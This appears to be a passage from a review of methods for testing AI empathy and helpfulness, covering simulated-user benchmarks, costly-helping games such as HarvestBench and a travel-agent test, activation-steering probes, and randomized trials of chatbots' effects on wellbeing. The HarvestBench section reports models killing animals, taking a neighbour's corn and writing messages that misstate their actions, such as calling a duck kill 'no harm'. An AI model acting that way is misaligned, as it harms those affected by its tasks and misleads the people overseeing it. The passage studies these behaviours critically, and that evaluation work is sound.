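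A SAGE score of 60 therefore means little unless the reader knows which model played the user. The stable ranking is better evidence, but it doesn't answer the objection, because all four models could be wrong about people in the same way.

To check SAGE against human judgment, Zhang, Ma and colleagues showed four annotators 100 moments from the conversations and asked whether the character's emotion should go up or down. SAGE's answer matched an individual annotator's 85.3% of the time on average and the majority's 90% of the time, while the annotators agreed with one another 78.5% of the time. In a separate question, the annotators judged 89.5% of SAGE's thoughts and predictions reasonable, but they had already seen its answer.

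This is the strongest evidence for SAGE, and it shows that the model playing the character isn't reacting at random or in ways people find bizarre. But the annotators saw the same information as that model, including the hidden intention and the list of replies that would please or upset the character, so they were checking whether it had followed the script. They didn't have the character's problem. They also judged only the direction of each change, while the tested model's score depends on the size of the change too. An error of a few points at every turn could determine whether a conversation ends at 60 or 100.

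EMPA tests its score mainly by changing one thing at a time and checking that the score moves as expected. In 251 cases, the conversation and the reply stayed the same, but the character's priorities were altered so that the reply no longer fitted. The score fell in 72.5% of these cases, by 1.22 on average, but the median change was only −0.17, so in half the cases the score barely fell or even rose. When a simple weighted total of the judge's ratings replaced the projection, the score fell in only 46.2% of cases. The projection therefore helps the score respond to what a particular character needs.

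In another 98 cases, Zhang, Zhan and colleagues replaced the reply with stock sympathy, motivational slogans or psychological jargon. The score fell in 81.6% of them, by 4.36 on average. The projection made less difference here, since the simple total also fell in 85.9%. EMPA's rubric requires the judge to penalise showy empathy on all three axes, so the result mostly confirms that the judge followed its instructions. That is still useful, because when they scored only the strength of a reply and ignored its direction, the empty replies scored 1.65 points higher on average than the originals.

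These experiments test whether EMPA's score responds to the character's description, not whether a person who fitted that description would agree with the score. Zhang, Zhan and colleagues tried to find out in a small pilot where annotators studied a character and then rated the replies as if they were that person. The annotators disagreed widely. They found it hard to imagine being an elite climber or someone with a rare disease, and tended to rely on stereotypes. The developers therefore don't treat the human ratings as ground truth.

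That is a fair reason to distrust the pilot, but it also applies to the simulated user. If people can't reliably imagine how a climber with a career-ending injury would take a reply, it isn't obvious why we should trust a language model's answer. The model's answers are more consistent, but they could all reflect the same stereotype.

ImpactBench is less open to this objection because its judge doesn't have to infer how anyone feels. It still needs simulated users who behave plausibly, since a model might respond differently to a real teenager. Experts rated 81.4% of the sampled conversations as realistic, though a conversation that looks realistic may still differ from the one a real user would have had. The experts agreed with the judge's verdicts in 80.5% of assessments.

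A direct test would start with people who have problems of their own. The nurse, for instance, could talk to a chatbot about her guilt and rate how she feels from 0 to 100 after each reply. The researchers would then give a simulated user her background and the same transcript, one reply at a time, and compare the changes it predicts with the changes she reported. They would need to do this with many people and check that the predictions beat a simple rule such as "every reply helps a little". They should also include people whom the simulator is likely to misjudge, such as those who find warmth from a machine unpleasant. If the predictions held up, a simulated user could reasonably stand in for such people during a conversation. The researchers would still need a trial with real users to find out whether the nurse is sleeping better two weeks later.

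## Testing whether a model helps when helping has a cost

Researchers test whether a model is willing to help by giving it a task in which it encounters someone in need and would lose time, points or progress by helping them.

Suppose a hospital has a model fill next week's rota and scores it on how many shifts it fills by midnight. The nurse asks to swap her Thursday shift and explains why, but finding cover for her would take so long that two other shifts would stay empty. A tester could give the model credit for noticing (its reasoning mentions her Friday appointment), stating concern (it writes that it is sorry about her mother), acting (it looks for cover anyway), or changing her state (she gets to the appointment and is less frightened). A model could do some of these without the others, such as saying it is sorry but leaving her on the Thursday shift. Most tests of this kind score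 only the action.

### What models say and what they choose

In *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?*, Andric (2025) had 24 models rate themselves on 15 statements about altruism and then make 17 forced choices, such as whether to spend a free Saturday relaxing or helping a neighbour move. The self-ratings averaged 77.5% on a scale from 0 to 100%, while the models picked the unselfish option 65.6% of the time. Andric calls the difference a "virtue signaling gap".

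The two percentages can't be compared directly, though, because the first is a position on a seven-point agreement scale and the second depends on how hard the dilemmas are. In one dilemma, the options are to swim out to a drowning stranger or wait for help. A sensible adviser could well recommend waiting, and more dilemmas like that would widen the gap without any change in the models. The correlation between self-ratings and choices is more informative. It was 0.36 (95% confidence interval −0.04 to 0.66), so a model's self-rating might predict its choices fairly well or not at all. The models also gave up nothing by choosing to help, because Andric told them they were advising a friend.

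Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026), in *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, gave five models real computing work alongside another AI model. Whether the recipients have any welfare is an open question, but the set-up separates comfort from help that requires giving something up. In one environment, a model's jobs fill a shared queue, and a second agent can't run anything unless the first gives up some of its places. Grok 4.3 gave up places more readily than the other four models, yet it almost never comforted another agent. Across the environments, Claude Opus 4.8 offered comfort more often than material help, and GPT-5.5 did the reverse. Scoring only comforting words would have ranked Grok near the bottom, even though it was the most willing to give up places in the queue.

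Cassel and colleagues also varied how much other work Opus 4.8 would leave undone by helping. The model monitored conversations between agents, and in one condition it could step in when one agent used harsh language towards another. In three of the six test conversations, it always stepped in when doing so would leave fewer than three other conversations unreviewed, and stepped in less often as that number rose towards 200. The other three didn't show this pattern. A refusal is hard to interpret when helping one party could harm others. Here, stepping in less often isn't necessarily less caring, since the unreviewed conversations might contain other victims.

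### The Empathy-in-Action scenarios

Empathy-in-Action is a set of five game-like scenarios that two developers released as code in 2024. In each, the model makes less progress on its task if it stops to help someone. In The Protector, the model is collecting coins when it comes across someone being harassed. In The Listener, it encounters a person in a suicidal crisis. The other three are Food Delivery, The Maze and The Duel.

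Running the games is expensive, so Cadile (2025), in *Detecting and Steering LLMs' Empathy in Action*, looked for a cheaper signal inside the model. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4 Turbo wrote 50 pairs of texts about the scenarios, one under an instruction to put human wellbeing first and the other under an instruction to put efficiency first. Cadile then recorded the internal activity **h** of three small models as they read the texts. For each model, he subtracted the average activity for the task-focused texts from the average for the empathic ones, and scaled the result to length 1:

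$$\mathbf{d} = \frac{\bar{\mathbf{h}}_{\text{empathic}} - \bar{\mathbf{h}}_{\text{task}}}{\lVert \bar{\mathbf{h}}_{\text{empathic}} - \bar{\mathbf{h}}_{\text{task}} \rVert}$$

This direction serves as a probe. The score of a new text is **h** · **d**, which is higher when the model's activity points further in the empathic direction.

Cadile tested the probes on 30 held-out texts. At each model's best layer, a randomly chosen empathic text outscored a randomly chosen task-focused one between 99.6% and 100% of the time. But the two kinds of text came from opposite instructions, so they probably differed in many ways. When Cadile removed 41 empathy-related words, such as "compassion", one model's probe did just as well. However, the words he names are all typical of the empathic texts, so the probe could still have identified the task-focused texts by words such as "objective" and "efficient".

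To test whether the direction influences what a model writes, Cadile added a multiple of it to the model's activity during generation, a technique called steering:

$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + \alpha\,\mathbf{d}$$

A positive α should make the reply more empathic and a negative one more focused on the task. This succeeded 65.3% of the time for Qwen2.5-7B and 61.7% for Phi-3-mini. Both models scored exactly 50% on The Listener, which is about what chance would give if a success means any shift in the intended direction. They already responded to the suicidal person with a lot of empathy, so a push towards more could add little. For a third model, Dolphin, pushes towards empathy succeeded 94.4% of the time, but pushes the other way produced empty replies or strings such as "move move move move".

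When steered towards empathy in The Protector, Qwen wrote that it couldn't ignore someone in distress and would intervene. Qwen wasn't playing the game and had no coins to lose, so this was only a statement of concern.

The evidence linking the probes to behaviour is even weaker. The Phi-3 probe's scores correlated 0.71 with human ratings of empathy, but on only 12 completions (95% confidence interval about 0.23 to 0.91), none of which were moves in the games. On the same 12 texts, the Qwen and Dolphin probes' scores barely correlated with the Phi-3 probe's (−0.06 and 0.18). Cadile attributes this to the models' different internal coordinates. But each probe can only work on its own model's activity, which has 3,584 dimensions in Qwen and 3,072 in Phi-3, so two probes that both detected empathy should still have ranked the texts similarly.

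All 12 scores were negative, from −10 to −24, with the empathic texts closer to zero. Cadile suggests that the probe may detect an "absence of task focus" instead of the presence of empathy. The negative scores don't establish this, since zero has no special meaning on the scale. A better reason to take the suggestion seriously is that every empathic training text was also less focused on the task, so the probe couldn't learn to distinguish empathy from a lack of task focus. A tester could check this by scoring a text in which the player stops collecting coins to admire the view. If it scores as high as a text in which the player stops to help the victim, the probe detects a lack of task focus.

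*Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026) starts from a similar contrast, between generous and selfish personas in otherwise identical prompts, but measures the share of an endowment that a model gives to another player. With no persona, the models gave away 46.4% on average. If changing an internal feature changes that share, it has changed the model's choice as well as its tone.

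### Plans for a sad person at home

Another way to test more than a model's wording is to have it plan physical help. *EmpathyAgent* (Chen, Ge and colleagues, 2025) provides 10,000 scenes in a simulated home where an agent can fetch objects and switch on appliances. In one scene, a person sits on the sofa and sighs, and the agent brings some water. The model receives the person's background and what they say and do, then must describe the situation, propose a plan in words, or list actions that the simulator can carry out.

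The researchers compare the model's list of actions with a reference plan by calculating how many actions the two share, how similar they are when the actions are weighted, and the longest sequence of shared actions in the same order, allowing other actions in between. Suppose the reference plan is to go to the table, take a chocolate bar, go to the bedroom and put the bar on the bedside table. A model that fills a glass of water, goes to the bedroom and hands over the water matches one action out of four. The person might have preferred the water, but the score doesn't take that into account.

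A language model also wrote the reference plans. For each scene, GPT-4o picked the more empathetic of two plans, using examples that people had labelled. Training the small model Llama 3 8B on these plans raised its overlap with the references from 0.7% to 55.9%, compared with 40.0% for GPT-4-turbo. Llama learned to write plans like the references, but the evidence that people find its plans more empathetic than GPT-4-turbo's comes from only ten pairs of plans.

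GPT-4-turbo also rated plans from 1 to 10 on eight qualities. In the action task, GPT-4o scored 8.08 for helpfulness but only 5.69 for taking account of the particular person. A model judge can therefore rate a plan as helpful even when it fits the person poorly. The simulated character never reacts, so the test doesn't show whether the plan would have helped. Chen and colleagues gave the agent no other task, so it gives up nothing by fetching the chocolate. EmpathyAgent tests whether a model can plan help, which it must be able to do before it can help when helping means giving something up.

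### Two units of fuel for a pig

*HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model will use a stated amount of fuel to spare an animal. The model directs two tractors that bring corn to a barn. When an animal blocks the route, the autopilot stops and offers three options. For a pig, these might be to drive over it with no extra fuel, swerve around it for 2 units of fuel, or leave the pasture altogether for 12. A program counts the animals killed, so the score doesn't depend on a model judge. Hitting a rock loses 10 units, and all nine models avoided at least 99% of the rocks, which shows that they could take fuel losses into account.

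Each model played under two briefings. One says that the crew will be scored on crops, teamwork and "morality", but doesn't define morality. The other, neutral briefing leaves morality out. Neither mentions animals. The table shows how often each model drove over what was in its way.

| Model | Animals, morality briefing | Hay bales, morality briefing | Animals, neutral briefing |
|---|---|---|---|
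| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.4% | 70% | 100.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.9% | 1% | 84.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.4% | 92% | 100.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.5% | 95% | 98.4% |
| GPT-5 mini | 5.4% | 97% | 91.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 17.8% | 100% | No comparable run |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 38.7% | 100% | 100.0% |
| Mistral Small | 88.8% | 100% | 92.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 98.8% | 99% | 98.8% |

The hay bales help separate concern for animals from general caution. Sol spared almost every animal, but also almost every bale, and its stated reason for sparing the bales was to avoid damage. DeepSeek drove over 92% of the bales and only 2.4% of the animals, which is better evidence that it treated animals differently.

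When the briefing left out the word "morality", the models that had spared most animals killed nearly all of them. The instruction also needed reasoning to work. Switching off Haiku's reasoning under the morality briefing raised its kill rate from 4.5% to 94.3%.

Raising the price made some models less merciful. Sonnet 5 drove over 17% of animals when swerving cost 1 unit of fuel and 38.7% when it cost 8. Economists describe this kind of response with an elasticity, which is roughly the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. Sonnet's kill rate at 2 units was 19.0%, so between 2 and 8 units its elasticity was:

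$$\varepsilon = \frac{\log 38.7 - \log 19.0}{\log 8 - \log 2} \approx 0.51$$

A 1% increase in the fuel needed for a detour went with about a 0.5% higher kill rate. Terra still spared about 95% of animals when the detour used the most fuel, and GPT-5 mini's kill rate showed no clear change with fuel use. Some models also drove over animals when the detour used no extra fuel, so saving fuel can't have been the only reason.

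The penalty for sparing animals was less serious than it looked. No tractor ever ran out of fuel, and Terra, which killed the smallest share of animals, also delivered the most crops. The models couldn't have known this when they chose, but HarvestBench doesn't show what they would do if sparing a pig meant losing the harvest.

The effect of the moral instruction also depended on the rest of the briefing, which originally included four bullet points on operating the tractor. Gemini's kill rate was 38.7% with the bullet points and about 4% without them. Sonnet 5's was 17.8% with them and about 3% without. A passage of the same length about things like the weather had no such effect, so the added length doesn't explain the difference. Brazilek and colleagues think the bullet points led the models to answer as machine operators following rules. A company that adds a line about kindness to an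 agent's instructions can't assume it will still work alongside the other instructions.

The models' messages predicted their behavior poorly. Gemini wrote about putting "real-world moral consideration over strict in-game efficiency", but it killed more than a third of the animals it met. Terra never used the words "moral" or "welfare" in about 940 messages about obstacles, yet it killed only three animals in 712 encounters. Sonnet 5 wrote "Duck ahead, driving through, no harm to tractor" when it killed a duck.

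### When nothing points to the animal

HarvestBench names the animal and has the model decide what to do about it. In everyday use, a model often has to notice the problem itself. *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight* (Brazilek, Christoph and colleagues, 2026) tests whether ten models do so when acting as travel agents. A user asks for an outing without mentioning animals, and the model searches a catalogue of six to eight options and buys tickets. In Seville, for example, the user wants an authentic cultural spectacle, and the options include a bullfight, a flamenco show and a night tour of a palace.

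A model gets credit if it declines to book or books something that doesn't exploit animals. Picking at random would get credit 65% of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 64.7%, and the other nine models scored significantly below the random rate, with GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 lowest at 19%.

In each catalogue, the researchers made the harmful option the best match for the request, so these results don't mean that the models prefer cruelty. An agent that thought only about the request would book the harmful option almost every time and score close to 0%, so even 19% might reflect some concern. Measuring how much would require data on what human travel agents book in the same situations, which the researchers plan to collect.

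The models' scores rose by between 17 and 77 percentage points, and by 48 on average, when their instructions said they worked for a company that favours trips that are good for "the people, animals, and places" involved. Most of the models could evidently take animals into account but didn't do so reliably without being prompted to, a failure that resembles the explicit-to-applied gap.

Results varied widely by activity. The models avoided a dolphin swim in Hawaii 83% of the time but a marine park in Orlando only 1% of the time. They tended to do better on activities where a larger share of public discussion concerns animal welfare (a rank correlation of 0.58 across the 13 scenarios). A model may have learned which attractions people criticise without learning to check whether an animal suffers.

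Noticing a harm and giving something up to avoid it also seem to be different abilities. Of four models with results on both benchmarks, Gemini 2.5 Flash did best on the travel agent benchmark and worst on the tractor benchmark.

### Is it indifference or obedience?

A model that drives over a pig may be following its instructions. Under the instructions behind Cadile's task-focused texts, the model had to treat "all elements of the scenario as variables to be optimized". A model that ignores a distressed person under those instructions is obeying them, and it would be a mistake to call it indifferent. Even HarvestBench's neutral briefing includes an instruction not to waste fuel or time, so a swerve that uses 2 units goes against the model's instructions.

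Obedience doesn't explain why an agent would drive over an animal when the detour uses no extra fuel. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) describes a related case in which AI agents could do favours for other agents while working on their own tasks. They did so 86% of the time with 15 turns per task, 43% with 8 turns, and never with 4. When the researchers added an instruction to help where possible, the rate at 4 turns rose to 87%. The agents were therefore able to help within four turns, but without the instruction they stopped offering when turns were scarce.

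Obedience can also explain why the models spared animals, since a model that spares a pig to score well is following instructions too. Under the morality briefing, the models typically reasoned from the scoring criteria, with arguments such as that a moral agent wouldn't run over a pig. When the researchers told Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5 that their treatment of animals would count towards the score, both killed fewer than 1% of the animals.

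A better test could use a briefing that says the driver may depart from the plan for a good reason without losing points, but doesn't mention morality. A model that had kept to the plan only because it was following instructions should then start to swerve, while an indifferent one should carry on as before. The distinction matters less to the nurse than to a psychologist, because either kind of model would leave her on the rota unless the hospital had written the right instructions.

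### From pigs to people

Compassion for one kind of recipient might not carry over to another, a concern shared by researchers who train models to care about animals. A model that learns concern for pigs, for example, might extend it to dogs but not to people. CaML's *MORU a benchmark for generalized moral compassion* tests for this with 201 questions that cover vulnerable humans, possible alien organisms and digital minds. Ten models scored between 67.6% and 84.4%. However, the models only write answers, so they don't have to give anything up to show compassion. GPT-5.2 had the highest score, yet it was among the weakest models on the travel-agent test under the neutral instructions.

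HarvestBench also has some evidence about harm to people, because the tractors can take corn from a neighbour's field. Models that killed more animals tended to steal more corn, but with only nine models this could easily be chance. The moral instruction that saved so many animals did not significantly change how much the models stole. Perhaps they needed something to stop them and spell out the choice, as the autopilot did for animals.

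All nine models also drove over wild animals more often than farmed ones, by 0.6 to 24.5 percentage points, and boars fared worse than pigs. The models may have been protecting the farmer's property or may have regarded some of the wild animals as pests, so their apparent compassion for the pig may partly be concern for its owner.

Animal tests are still useful for studying how a model weighs a side effect against its task, and they may reveal differences between models that a human victim would hide. If the autopilot had stopped in front of an injured farmhand, every model would probably have swerved, and this ceiling effect would have left no differences to compare. Tests of concern for people should involve less serious needs and require the model to give up more to help. For example, a farmhand with a twisted ankle could ask for a lift that would use 40 units of fuel and lose the model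 one load of corn, and the tester could increase these losses until the model drove on.

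## What trials find when people's wellbeing is the outcome

Researchers test whether a chatbot improves people's wellbeing by comparing its users with a control group, to estimate how the users would have fared without it.

### How a trial estimates an effect

Suppose a hospital recruits 200 nurses who have just had bad news about a relative. They rate their mood from 0 to 100 as a baseline. A computer then picks half of them at random to talk to a chatbot about the news. The other half, the control group, write about it on their own for the same length of time. Two weeks later, at the follow-up, all the nurses rate their mood again.

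| Group | Average mood before | Average mood two weeks later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 40 | 55 | +15 |
| Writing | 42 | 57 | +15 |

Suppose too that every single nurse feels better. Those who used the chatbot may well give it the credit, but its effect is the difference between the two groups' changes:

$$\text{effect} = (55 - 40) - (57 - 42) = 0$$

The nurses joined at a bad time, which would tend to pass anyway, and some will also have had better news from the consultant. Random assignment spreads such influences evenly across the groups, apart from chance differences, so subtracting one group's change from the other's removes them. The comparison also needs the baseline scores because the writing group started 2 points higher, and the final scores alone would make the chatbot look slightly harmful.

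An effect of zero here means that the chatbot helped no more than writing did, though it may still have helped. If the control group had just waited, and their mood had risen by 5 points, the same chatbot would have had an effect of 10.

To compare trials that use different scales, researchers often divide the difference between groups' average scores by the standard deviation, which measures how much people's scores vary. The result is called *d*. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

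### Twenty minutes of advice from GPT-4o

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest of these trials, run by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies risks from AI. In July 2025, 2,302 adults who were broadly representative of the UK population each talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes.

The trial had nine groups of roughly 256 people each. In eight groups, people talked to GPT-4o about a problem with their health, career or relationships. Each of these groups used a different combination of three choices about GPT-4o's instructions: whether they stressed safety, whether they asked for specific, actionable advice, and whether they included the person's background and questionnaire answers. The ninth group, the control, talked to GPT-4o about a hobby or interest.

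All participants filled in questionnaires before the conversation and right after it, and about 95% did so again two to three weeks later. Luettgau and colleagues combined ten measures into a single wellbeing score. The measures included depression, anxiety, physical symptoms, sleep, mood, social life and feelings about work.

At the follow-up, 75.6% of people in the advice groups said they had followed GPT-4o's advice. In the hobby group, 59.5% said the same, because GPT-4o also made suggestions in those conversations, about 0.4 per exchange. Giving GPT-4o people's personal details raised the share from 73.6% to 77.7%. Even among people with the most severe problems, 62% said they had followed the advice. These figures are self-reported, and some people may have misremembered or wanted to seem cooperative.

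The advice did not leave people better off than a chat about hobbies:

| Wellbeing compared with the hobby group | Difference in change | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All advice groups, right after | −0.09 | −0.15 to −0.03 |
| All advice groups, two to three weeks later | −0.02 | −0.07 to 0.04 |
| Groups with personal details, right after | −0.07 | −0.13 to −0.01 |
| Groups with personal details, two to three weeks later | 0.00 | −0.06 to 0.06 |

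Scores of this kind usually have a standard deviation close to 1, so even the immediate difference is very small. Luettgau and colleagues write that personal advice "temporarily reduced well-being", but this is relative to people who had just spent 20 minutes talking about hobbies. They report that the hobby conversations temporarily raised wellbeing, which accounts for at least part of the gap. The immediate score is also insensitive because several of the questionnaires, in their standard wording, ask about the past two weeks, which a 20-minute conversation can't change.

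The later null result is fairly informative because the sample was large enough that the interval includes only a tiny benefit or a small harm from discussing a problem instead of a hobby. About 6% to 8% of people in each group moved into the clinical range for depression or anxiety, or showed a reliable worsening of symptoms. These rates barely differed between groups, which suggests that the near-zero average doesn't hide some people getting much better while others got much worse.

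At the follow-up, wellbeing had improved more among people who had followed the advice than among those who hadn't, by 0.11. This is weak evidence that the advice helped those who took it, because the same comparison gave 0.17 in the hobby group, and tips about hobbies seem unlikely to help people more than advice about their marriages. More probably, people who act on suggestions, or like to report that they have, are also more likely to report feeling better.

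The paper's title also claims that AI advice "does not improve their well-being", which is broader than the trial can support. Every participant talked to GPT-4o, so the trial can't show how people would have fared without a conversation. By the follow-up, wellbeing in both the advice and hobby groups had returned roughly to baseline, so a large lasting benefit from either kind of chat is unlikely.

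Other features of the trial limit how widely the result applies. It tested one conversation with a 2024 model, in a general population whose problems were mostly not severe, which left many people little room to improve. A filter blocked replies that an automated grader flagged as harmful. Without the filter, 22 of the 2,302 people would have seen at least one potentially harmful reply.

Two of the researchers work or have worked at Limbic AI, which develops AI for mental health care. The company could gain from evidence that a general-purpose chatbot does no lasting good, so this interest deserves the same scrutiny as a developer's interest in a positive result.

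### Happier than after journaling

A second study, *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (Heffner, Qin and colleagues, 2025), also measured people's feelings right after a conversation and found a benefit. Participants rated how happy they were at that moment from 0 to 100. The 334 people in the chatbot group had three conversations of about five minutes each, on topics such as gratitude, regret or a time when they had felt depressed. A comparison group of 193 people wrote for about a minute on each of twelve such topics.

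People were happier after the chatbot conversations. The reported test statistic (*t* = 5.32) implies a difference of very roughly half a standard deviation. The difference was about 7 points larger for negative topics than for positive ones. Heffner and colleagues suggest this is because the chatbot broadly matched people's tone but was usually somewhat more cheerful, and on negative topics people's messages gradually became more positive too.

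The passage of time could explain some of this benefit. Someone who journals about being hurt rates their happiness within about a minute of recalling it, while someone in the chatbot group does so about five minutes after first bringing it up. The journal entries were also short, averaging 12 words. Therapeutic writing exercises usually ask for much more, so the chatbot's benefit over these entries might not hold against the kind of journaling people do to feel better.

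Heffner and colleagues assigned the topics at random, but unless they also assigned people at random to the chatbot or the journal, the groups could have differed from the start. People's first messages to the chatbot, written before it replied, resembled the journal entries in length, tone and content. This makes it less likely that the groups approached the task differently, but it doesn't show that they were equally happy beforehand. Three of the researchers work at Google DeepMind, whose parent company sells chatbots.

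This result and the AI Security Institute's can both be right, because the effect of a conversation depends on what it is compared with. Suppose that, right after the activity, average happiness is 45 for people who wrote about a painful event, 55 for people who discussed it with a chatbot, and 60 for people who chatted about their hobbies. Discussing the event with a chatbot then raises happiness by 10 points compared with writing about it, but lowers it by 5 compared with the hobby chat. Neither comparison shows how long the difference lasts, and Heffner and colleagues' measure of momentary happiness wasn't designed to.

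### Writing tasks and word games

*The efficacy, feasibility, and technical outcomes of a GPT-4o-based chatbot Amanda* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that closely resembles the invented example of the 200 nurses. The researchers recruited people who wanted to work on a problem in their romantic relationship. They built Amanda by instructing GPT-4o to act as a relationship therapist who reflects, validates, asks one question at a time and holds back suggestions until late in the conversation.

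In a single session of 15 to 30 minutes, 130 people talked to Amanda and 128 did a writing exercise. Those in the writing group described a recent disagreement, then thought about it as a neutral person who wanted the best for everyone. In an earlier trial, this exercise had helped preserve the quality of marriages, so it was a demanding control.

Two weeks later, 13 of the 14 outcomes had improved across the two groups, with hardly any difference between them.

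| Outcome | Amanda: before → two weeks later | Writing: before → two weeks later | Difference in change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wellbeing (WHO-5) | 4.08 → 4.30 | 4.14 → 4.32 | +0.04 |
| Relationship satisfaction | 15.89 → 16.46 | 16.58 → 16.95 | +0.20 |
| Distress about the problem | 3.92 → 3.20 | 3.50 → 2.82 | −0.04 |
| Hopefulness about the problem | 5.56 → 5.66 | 5.70 → 5.94 | −0.14 |

Right after the session, Amanda had an advantage on one measure, how often people withdraw when their partner presses them. The advantage had faded by the follow-up, and with 14 outcomes tested, one such result could easily be chance. The writing group was less distressed overall, but it had also been less distressed before the session.

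Vowels and colleagues conclude that both interventions were effective, but the trial can't establish this because it had no group that did neither. People who volunteered a relationship problem may have been going through a bad period, and some would have felt better two weeks later whatever they did. The lack of a difference between Amanda and the writing task also doesn't prove that they work equally well. Most participants were already satisfied with their relationships, which left little room for either one to do better than the other.

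The analysis also slightly favours a positive result. It left out people who didn't finish their task, and some of them may have stopped because it wasn't helping. An intention-to-treat analysis, which keeps everyone in the group they were randomly assigned to, avoids this problem. The researchers had made the chatbot themselves and predicted that it would beat the writing task, so the null result at least went against their hopes.

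Coders gave all of Amanda's conversations the top empathy score, 3 out of 3. Because the score did not vary, the researchers could not have used it to predict who improved.

One session may be too little. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) had people spend at least 10 minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika, a popular companion chatbot, or playing word games such as Wordle. The analysis covers only the 155 people who finished, out of 183 who enrolled.

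The groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, measured with a 20-item questionnaire, or in social health, which includes a sense of belonging. Guingrich and Graziano give no effect sizes for these comparisons, so this null result is much less informative than the AI Security Institute's. With about 78 people in each group, a simple comparison would detect a true difference of 0.33 standard deviations only about half the time. A very large effect on loneliness is therefore unlikely, but the trial could have missed a modest benefit or harm.

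The groups did differ on one measure, the "desire to socially connect". On days 7 and 14, the Replika users scored about 1.9 on a five-point scale, compared with 1.5 for the word-game players. By day 21 the difference was no longer significant. The higher scores could mean that the chatbot encouraged people to seek company. They could also mean that people felt more alone, because the questions are about whether they want or need someone to talk to, support or company "right now".

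People's opinions of Replika are an unreliable guide to its effects too. Those who saw it as more humanlike were much more likely to say it had helped their relationships with family and friends (a correlation of 0.71 on day 21), but seeing it as humanlike was not significantly correlated with their social health scores. They may have noticed a benefit that the questionnaire missed, or they may have liked Replika and assumed it was doing them good.

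### Apps tested against a waiting list

The clearest benefits beyond the first few minutes come from two trials in which the control group had no substitute activity. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (Cachia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), 486 students at three American colleges either got an app called Flourish or went on a waiting list for six weeks. The researchers asked the app group to use it at least two days a week. The app's chatbot ran on GPT-4o and a smaller version of it. It talked to users about their mood and suggested activities such as breathing exercises, writing down three good things, or complimenting someone.

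At week 6, students with the app reported more positive feelings, such as being calm or cheerful, with a *d* of 0.33. That figure compares the two groups' scores at week 6. Their changes since the start differ by less:

| Positive feelings (0 to 36) | Week 0 | Week 6 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flourish | 18.93 | 19.38 | +0.45 |
| Waiting list | 18.48 | 17.21 | −1.27 |

The difference in change between the groups is 1.72 points, or about 0.26 standard deviations. This is approximate because some students skipped surveys. About three quarters of the difference comes from the decline in the control group. Preventing a decline can be a real effect, and Cachia and colleagues say that Flourish partly works this way, by buffering students against the stress of term. But it would be misleading to say simply that the app made students happier.

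Loneliness fell in both groups, but by about 0.28 points more in the app group, on a scale from 3 to 9. The app group also did better on belonging, resilience, mindfulness and a broad measure of flourishing. These results all had *p*-values between 0.03 and 0.05. (A *p*-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the app had no effect.) With so many outcomes, one or two such results could be due to chance, but it would be less usual for this many to be in the same direction. Cachia and colleagues found no significant effect on negative feelings, depression, anxiety or stress.

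Comparison with a waiting list leaves it unclear whether students were helped by the chatbot, the activities it suggested, or just having something to do for the study. Students given a wellbeing app might also have rated themselves more generously, as the researchers acknowledge. The students' comments afterwards don't rule this out, because they could be biased in the same way.

Two of the researchers are employees and directors of the company that makes Flourish, and a third advises it and owns shares. This is a reason to want an independent replication, but the team made the result easier to trust by registering their hypotheses in advance, keeping everyone in the analysis however little they used the app, and publishing the data. The researchers who ran recruitment and data collection reported no conflicts of interest.

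*Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment* (Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues) reports a trial of Therabot, a chatbot designed to treat people with clinical symptoms. The trial recruited 210 adults through advertisements on Meta's platforms. They had depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. Some received Therabot, with daily prompts to use it for four weeks, and the rest went on a waiting list. Symptoms improved more in the chatbot group for all three conditions, according to Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025).

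Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports the trial's best-known number, an average fall of 51% in symptoms among people with depression who used Therabot. This is not an effect in the sense used here, because it doesn't subtract the change in the waiting-list group. If symptoms in that group had fallen by 20%, for example, the difference would be 31 percentage points. Some improvement on the waiting list is expected, because depression often eases with time and people are especially likely to answer an advertisement for treatment when they feel at their worst.

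The clinical summary *Artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot reduced depression, anxiety, and eating disorder risk symptoms* (Cheng, 2026) rates the evidence as "Excellent". That seems fair for the claim that Therabot is better than waiting, but it would be too generous for the claim that people need this particular chatbot, since the trial didn't compare it with a self-help book or an ordinary chatbot. Michael Heinz and Nicholas Jacobson, the Dartmouth professors who led the trial, were also testing Dartmouth's own software.

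### A year with Character.AI

None of these trials lasted long enough to show the effects of long-term chatbot use. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a platform where people talk to invented characters, and 439 of them again about a year later. The researchers measured how intensively people used the chatbots, how much they used them for companionship and how much they confided in them. Their wellbeing questionnaire covered life satisfaction, mood, loneliness, belonging and support from others.

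People who used chatbots more intensively at the start tended to still do so a year later, and heavier use at that point was associated with lower wellbeing. Together, these two links give an indirect association of −0.03, so initial use one standard deviation higher predicts wellbeing only 0.03 standard deviations lower through this path. The indirect associations for companionship and confiding were −0.02. Initial use had no significant direct association with later wellbeing.

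Zhang, Zhao and colleagues argue that using chatbots reduces the time people spend with others. Heavier users did report spending less time with others in person, and people who spent less time with others had lower wellbeing. But the researchers asked about in-person time only in the second survey, when they also measured chatbot use and wellbeing. Someone who lost a partner in March might see fewer people by April, feel worse, and start talking to a chatbot every evening. The survey would show the same pattern even if the chatbot had done no harm or had helped.

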